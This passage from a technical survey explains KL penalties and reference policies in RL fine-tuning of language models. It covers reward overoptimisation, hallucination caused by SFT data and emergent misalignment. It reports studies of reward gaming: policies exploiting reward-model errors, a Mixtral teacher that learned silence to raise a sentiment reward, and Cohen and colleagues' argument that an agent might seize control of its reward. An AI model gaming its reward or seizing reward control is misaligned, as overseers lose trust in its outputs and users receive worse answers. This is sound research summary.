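The theorem guarantees the largest decline when the best response is only slightly better than the runner-up. At ε = 0.0001, the best response's probability must fall below one in ten billion, but the runner-up's reward is only 0.0003 lower, a difference few developers would mind. At ε = 0.01, the formula does not guarantee any decline. The demonstration with rewards of 1 and 0.8 is therefore better evidence that collapse can matter at ordinary levels of accuracy, although it is a single example.

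This kind of collapse also depends on there being a response nearly as good as the best one. With pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty, every correct response earns more than the average reward and every incorrect one earns less. In a model with a separate logit for each response and exact gradients, each step therefore raises the total probability of a correct response. Variety among correct responses still shrinks, because the logits of the likelier ones rise faster. A learned reward model gives graded scores, which produce many near-ties, so on this reasoning RLHF may be more prone to collapse than RLVR.

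Real language models share weights between responses and estimate gradients from samples, so they can also lose a correct answer in ways this model leaves out. The coding problem that Qwen could no longer solve after RL in Cheng and colleagues' study may be an example.

### What resets achieve in the model

In the demonstration, resets allowed Huang and colleagues to use a KL penalty about 30 times stronger than they could with a fixed reference. Training with the fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

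The strong penalty stops each round before the runner-up takes over. At each round's optimum, the best response becomes more likely relative to every other response, and the next round starts from there. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round ends close enough to its optimum, then for most prompts the policy stays at least half as likely as the starting policy to produce a best response.

The requirement that each round end "close enough" to its optimum is demanding. With rewards up to 1, β = 1 and a starting coverage of 6, coming within 0.01 of the maximum takes 249 rounds, each of which must end less than a hundred-millionth of a nat from its optimum. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since the demonstration worked with rounds of ten steps. The paper's complete guarantees for variants of PPO, GRPO and other algorithms also assume that only the weights in a final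 layer change and that the reward is a linear function of the model's existing features.

The theory therefore supports combining resets with a strong penalty, but developers of reasoning models usually don't do this. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and that many omit the KL penalty or set it much as they would for a fixed reference. DeepSeek reset the reference for R1-Zero but set β to 0.001, so the penalty can't have kept each round's update small in the way the theory requires. R1-Zero's success is consistent with resets being useful but provides little evidence for the theory's explanation of why.

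Resets also weaken the connection to the SFT model. Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions if every round reaches its optimum, but the effect of even a slight difference in reward grows with each round. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds by 1.1 after one round, by 2.7 after ten and by about 22,000 after a hundred. The policy steadily improves if the reward is accurate, but if the reward model is slightly biased towards flattery or length, resets amplify that bias too, whereas a fixed reference would have limited it.

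### Training without a KL penalty

Several RLVR projects leave out the penalty altogether. Huang and colleagues list DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open-source RL systems from 2025, and OLMo 3.

Dropping the penalty saves memory and leaves developers with one less setting to tune. A checker stays accurate however far the policy moves from its reference, and the policy has to move a long way to turn short answers into reasoning traces of thousands of tokens. At the values of β that developers choose, the penalty often has little effect on the optimum anyway, as in Tülu 3's RLVR stage.

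The policy is still tied to its starting point in three weaker ways:

- **Initial weights.** Training begins from the SFT model's weights and usually changes them slowly, as in Tülu 3's 70B run.
- **Sampling.** A behaviour that the starting policy never shows stays absent unless training on other responses happens to make it more likely.
- **Clipping.** PPO and GRPO stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds a set ratio to the probability at the start of the batch.

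Clipping slows changes to the policy but doesn't limit how much it can change in total. With an upper ratio limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.012 after one batch, about 0.06 after ten and 0.95 after 25. The policy can also exceed the limit within a single batch, because clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't prevent it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which PPO exceeded the nominal limits, and say it is still unknown whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse.

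Without the penalty, the objective doesn't preserve habits that the reward doesn't cover, or variety among equally good answers. R1-Zero's mixed languages and poor instruction following show what can happen when the reward is narrow, though its penalty was too weak to show whether a stronger one would have helped. Developers who drop the penalty have to protect such habits by other means, such as DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language. Huang and colleagues mention several methods for preserving variety, including treating low-probability tokens specially and applying a KL penalty in the opposite direction, which discourages the policy from abandoning responses that the reference gives.

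In Huang and colleagues' worst case, even a weak penalty is much better than none. By their proof, at ε = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.2, training needs at least 680 steps with a fixed reference and more than $10^{25}$ without a penalty. These are lower bounds for an artificial problem with a near-tie, not estimates for a real run. Dropping the penalty therefore seems riskier when rewards are graded than when answers pass or fail.

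DPO can also drop the reference, but it then needs a substitute. Two reference-free methods are ORPO, which adds an SFT term on the preferred responses, and SimPO, which divides each response's log-probability by its length. Both outperformed DPO in their original papers. When Liu and colleagues tuned β carefully, however, DPO beat ORPO and matched or beat a version of its own loss with the reference removed. Some of the apparent advantage of reference-free methods may therefore have come from comparing them with DPO at a poor value of β.

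### Practice in 2026

Published recipes for RL handle the reference in several different ways, according to Huang and colleagues' survey of the literature and the recipes described earlier:

| Reference for the KL penalty | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed copy of the starting policy | InstructGPT, Tülu 3 |
| Replaced at intervals by the current policy | DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek-R1, ProRL |
| Current policy, updated at every iteration | Kimi K1.5 and K2 |
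| Moving average of recent policies | EMA Policy Gradient |
| None | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, OLMo 3 |

Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models without an explicit penalty. The loss instead fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the current one to the reward, which has a similar effect.

The KL penalty is still standard in RLHF, according to the RLHF Book. Huang and colleagues say that developers typically measure it from the initial model to limit the harm from reward model errors. In DPO, the SFT model is still the usual reference, although the experiments above suggest that an aligned model related to the starting model can do better.

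There is no standard practice for RLVR. Many developers omit the penalty, others keep a small one and reset its reference policy, and Huang and colleagues find little consistency in core choices even among leading open models. Most of the recipes in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and they may not reflect current practice at companies that don't publish their methods.

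## Reward overoptimisation: what the reference policy prevents and what it passes on

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The measured reward then keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation. The KL penalty can limit this by keeping the policy close to the SFT model, but it can also preserve faults that the SFT model learned from its data.

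### Why reward errors grow with distance

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses that mostly came from the SFT model. Suppose those responses run from 50 to 300 words, and people usually prefer the longer one because it contains more information. The reward model can fit this data by giving longer responses higher scores, which also works on new responses from the SFT model. But a policy trained on these scores may write 1,000-word responses. The reward model has no data on responses of that length and may keep raising the score as they get longer, even when people would prefer something shorter.

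Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as their example of this failure, and report that policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers where short ones were better. They distinguish this failure from the effect of ordinary noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is real. Such noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the score but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls they observed mainly to responses outside the reward model's training range.

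### True reward against measured reward

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require fresh judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human comparisons, as the true or "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised the policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. All the policies started from SFT on the InstructGPT demonstrations.

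The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, the researchers fitted these formulas to the gold score, for best-of-n sampling and for RL with PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. It sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gains, and α sets how fast the score would rise without that effect. The two methods have different constants. The best-of-n score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the RL score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

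With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward from best-of-n peaks at 1.25, at a KL of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The reward would fall back to the SFT model's level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. RL isn't limited by sample count in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it successfully predicted results up to 60,000. The RL formula is less complete, since it implies an infinite slope at the start of training. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

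The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out errors in human labels, such as a preference for answers that merely look correct.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

Most of these RL runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the run earlier would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

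This is compatible with InstructGPT's results, where human ratings were best with a small KL penalty and poor with none. If a run would otherwise continue past the peak, a penalty that holds it back improves the final model. Stopping the run at the peak might work equally well, but developers can't find the peak from the training reward, which is still rising at that point.

Retraining the reward model on new responses helps more than stopping early. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the RL formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. This assumes the constants stay the same in every round and the distances sum to $d$.

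Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the useful KL budget depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

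$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If $p$ were 1, 10,000 comparisons would support a budget of about 9.9 nats and a million would support about 14.5. A hundred times as much data would therefore raise the maximum gain by only about 21%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variance. The value of $p$ for a real dataset is unknown, so developers can't use the bound directly to set a KL target.

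### Does a stronger SFT model overoptimise less?

A stronger SFT model needs less KL to reach a given quality, so a developer who stops at that quality should encounter fewer reward errors. This doesn't necessarily mean the model can be optimised further before its quality falls. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from RL, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

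The comparison covers only two policies, both fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, so it tests the effect of a larger base model rather than better SFT data. The theory from Aouad and colleagues can't establish the effect of better SFT data either, because it assumes that the reference policy chooses responses without regard to their quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives some evidence in favour of larger models. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, DPO and similar methods followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RL. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. But in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger model may do better because it represents preferences more accurately rather than because it starts from better responses. A direct test would vary the SFT data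 while keeping the base model and the reward fixed.

### Large reward errors at a small KL

A small KL divergence from the SFT model limits overoptimisation only if policies that close to it can't gain much from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that they can gain a lot when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential curve.

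Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than $t$ is $1/t^3$. One response in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000. A policy could write such responses once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behave like the SFT model. This would raise its average score by at least 1, with a KL of only about 0.013 nats. Writing responses overrated by more than a million, once in a million attempts, would raise the score by at least as much, with a KL of about 0.00003 nats. The true quality would barely change, because nearly all the responses would be unchanged.

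If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.013 nats could raise the average by at most 0.16. More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it probably fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for an extreme score brings no improvement.

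Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. Scores for text from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but the result for random tokens was less clear. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence from the reference policy by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out worse errors.

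The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist near the reference, not that RL will find them. In the example above, the policy would almost never sample a one-in-a-billion response unless milder versions of the same error led training towards it. The theorem's problem doesn't arise when the reward is bounded, as with a checker that returns 0 or 1, although the checker can still make mistakes.

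Heavy tails are not needed to explain what Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that reward errors depend on true quality, since features that raise the score by mistake may also make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

### Behaviour the demonstrators would never show

Developers want the policy to behave like the people who wrote the demonstrations, but the KL penalty measures its distance from a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the policy's distances from the demonstrators and from the imitator can be very different. Suppose the demonstrators never insult anyone, while the SFT model does so in 1% of its responses. The KL from the demonstrators to the SFT model can be just 0.01 nats, which makes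 the SFT model a close imitation by this measure. A policy that also insults people 1% of the time can have a KL of zero from the SFT model, but its KL from the demonstrators is infinite.

Their main argument concerns a much more capable agent, regularised towards an ideal imitator. The imitator gives some weight to every computable explanation of the demonstrations, and more to those with short descriptions. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the reward. The demonstrations can't count against this explanation, because it predicts ordinary human behaviour until the event.

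If adding that exception takes 20 bits, the explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An RL agent could then adopt the reward-maximising behaviour with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long it continued. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly. Their conclusion that such behaviour is dangerous also assumes that the reward is imperfect and that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself.

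Nobody can build this ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show the exact failure. They tested part of the argument using the Mixtral base model as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher, and a sentiment classifier rewarded it for positive replies from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5.

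With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because Mixtral also predicted silence once the conversation had gone quiet. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time, and to that of the 20-nat agents 88.7%. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so behaviour can change a lot even when the KL per token is small.

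Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent like this less than once in 22,000 conversations, the ratio that corresponds to 10 nats, but they didn't measure it. An SFT model trained on good teaching might also give silence a lower probability than Mixtral does.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the demonstrators. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of those models is the true one, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrators. There is no known practical way to build such an imitator, and an agent that stays close to human behaviour may give up some superhuman performance.

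### Unfamiliar facts in the SFT data

Demonstrations can also introduce faults into the reference policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret this policy as a Bayesian prior, which implies that a fault remains unless the reward penalises it. One common fault is hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether SFT on unfamiliar facts causes hallucination. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each factual question many times with different prompts, and sorted the questions by how reliably it answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on one group at a time. The table gives accuracy on new questions, both at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs.

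| Facts used for SFT | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never answered correctly | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and most of the drop in accuracy came after it had learned them. In the mixed datasets, the effect was close to linear. The linear fit predicted 44.2% accuracy after the model learned a dataset of only familiar facts, and 36.4% after it learned one in which half the facts were unfamiliar. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

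Stopping early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of all questions, so the share it got right overall fell to about 36%. The experiments used one model and short answers, and didn't include RL.

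Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Learning new facts lowered accuracy on known ones by about 15 points. A KL penalty during SFT, measured from a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model, cut this drop to about 2 points and still let the model learn the new facts.

Their results also challenge the usual explanation, that SFT on unfamiliar facts trains a model to guess. Training on new facts about invented places with realistic names damaged the model's recall of facts about real places, but training on a million facts about random identifiers did almost no damage, even though the answers were unfamiliar in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. If so, RL may have trouble repairing the damage, because a reward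 can discourage guessing but can reinforce a forgotten fact only if the policy still sometimes produces it.

### Whether later training removes hallucinations

The studies of later training compare hallucination after different kinds of training, usually with automated judgements of factual accuracy instead of human preferences. They don't track whether hallucination caused by a particular set of unfamiliar facts persists through RL. Their results depend heavily on which behaviour is rewarded.

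In *TruthRL* (2025), ordinary SFT raised both accuracy and hallucination. On a benchmark where the model could consult retrieved documents, RL with a truthfulness reward cut hallucination by 24.1% compared with prompting alone. A version with a binary reward had the highest accuracy but still hallucinated often and lost the ability to abstain. Rewarding only correct answers favours guessing, because "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

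A binary reward doesn't always have this effect. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used one based on checking responses against retrieved text, and the policy learned to admit uncertainty. RL reduced hallucination more than the alternatives. Further SFT on factual responses lowered Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate by only 1.0 point on long answers and 0.4 on short ones, while DPO lowered it by 8.5 and 3.4 points. This suggests that preference training can reduce hallucination without eliminating it.

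RL that rewards only mathematics and code has mixed effects on factual accuracy. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. All four models trained with both SFT and RL answered factual questions more accurately than their counterparts, while most of those trained with only one of the two were less accurate. One RL-only model scored 15.5% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 45.4% for its counterpart. The models also differed in size, data and developer, so the comparison doesn't prove that combining SFT and RL caused the improvement.

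Comparisons of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models depend heavily on the test. Yao and colleagues found that R1 correctly answered 28.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, while V3 answered 23.8%. But *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared the same models on three other benchmarks and found much more hallucination in R1. Both findings can be true, because a model that attempts more questions can give more correct answers and more false ones.

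### Narrow harmful data and broad misbehaviour

SFT data can also damage behaviour far outside its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated requests, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible.

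The misbehaviour appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early could often prevent it. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical data instead, stopping early avoided the broader untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Good earlier training may not offer the same protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model pretrained with an emphasis on well-behaved AI started with less misalignment, but became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning, like the other models.

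Later training can apparently reverse the damage. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on correct code realigned a model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. They found that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length, so some of it may have been a change in style.

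These recovery experiments used further fine-tuning on examples, not RLHF, so they don't show what a preference reward would do. If people or a reward model reliably gave harmful responses low scores, RL should make those responses rarer on the prompts used in training. The model could still respond harmfully to other prompts, where a developer might not notice.

RL could also amplify the fault if the reward model shares it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned existing reward models on 1,000 preference pairs that favoured harmful responses in a single domain. One model's preference for harm rose from 0% to between 86.0% and 97.3% across seven other domains, while similar training on politeness had no such effect. A policy trained against that reward model would receive higher rewards for harmful responses. A KL penalty measured from a sound SFT model would slow the damage,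 but it would offer little protection if the SFT model had the same fault.
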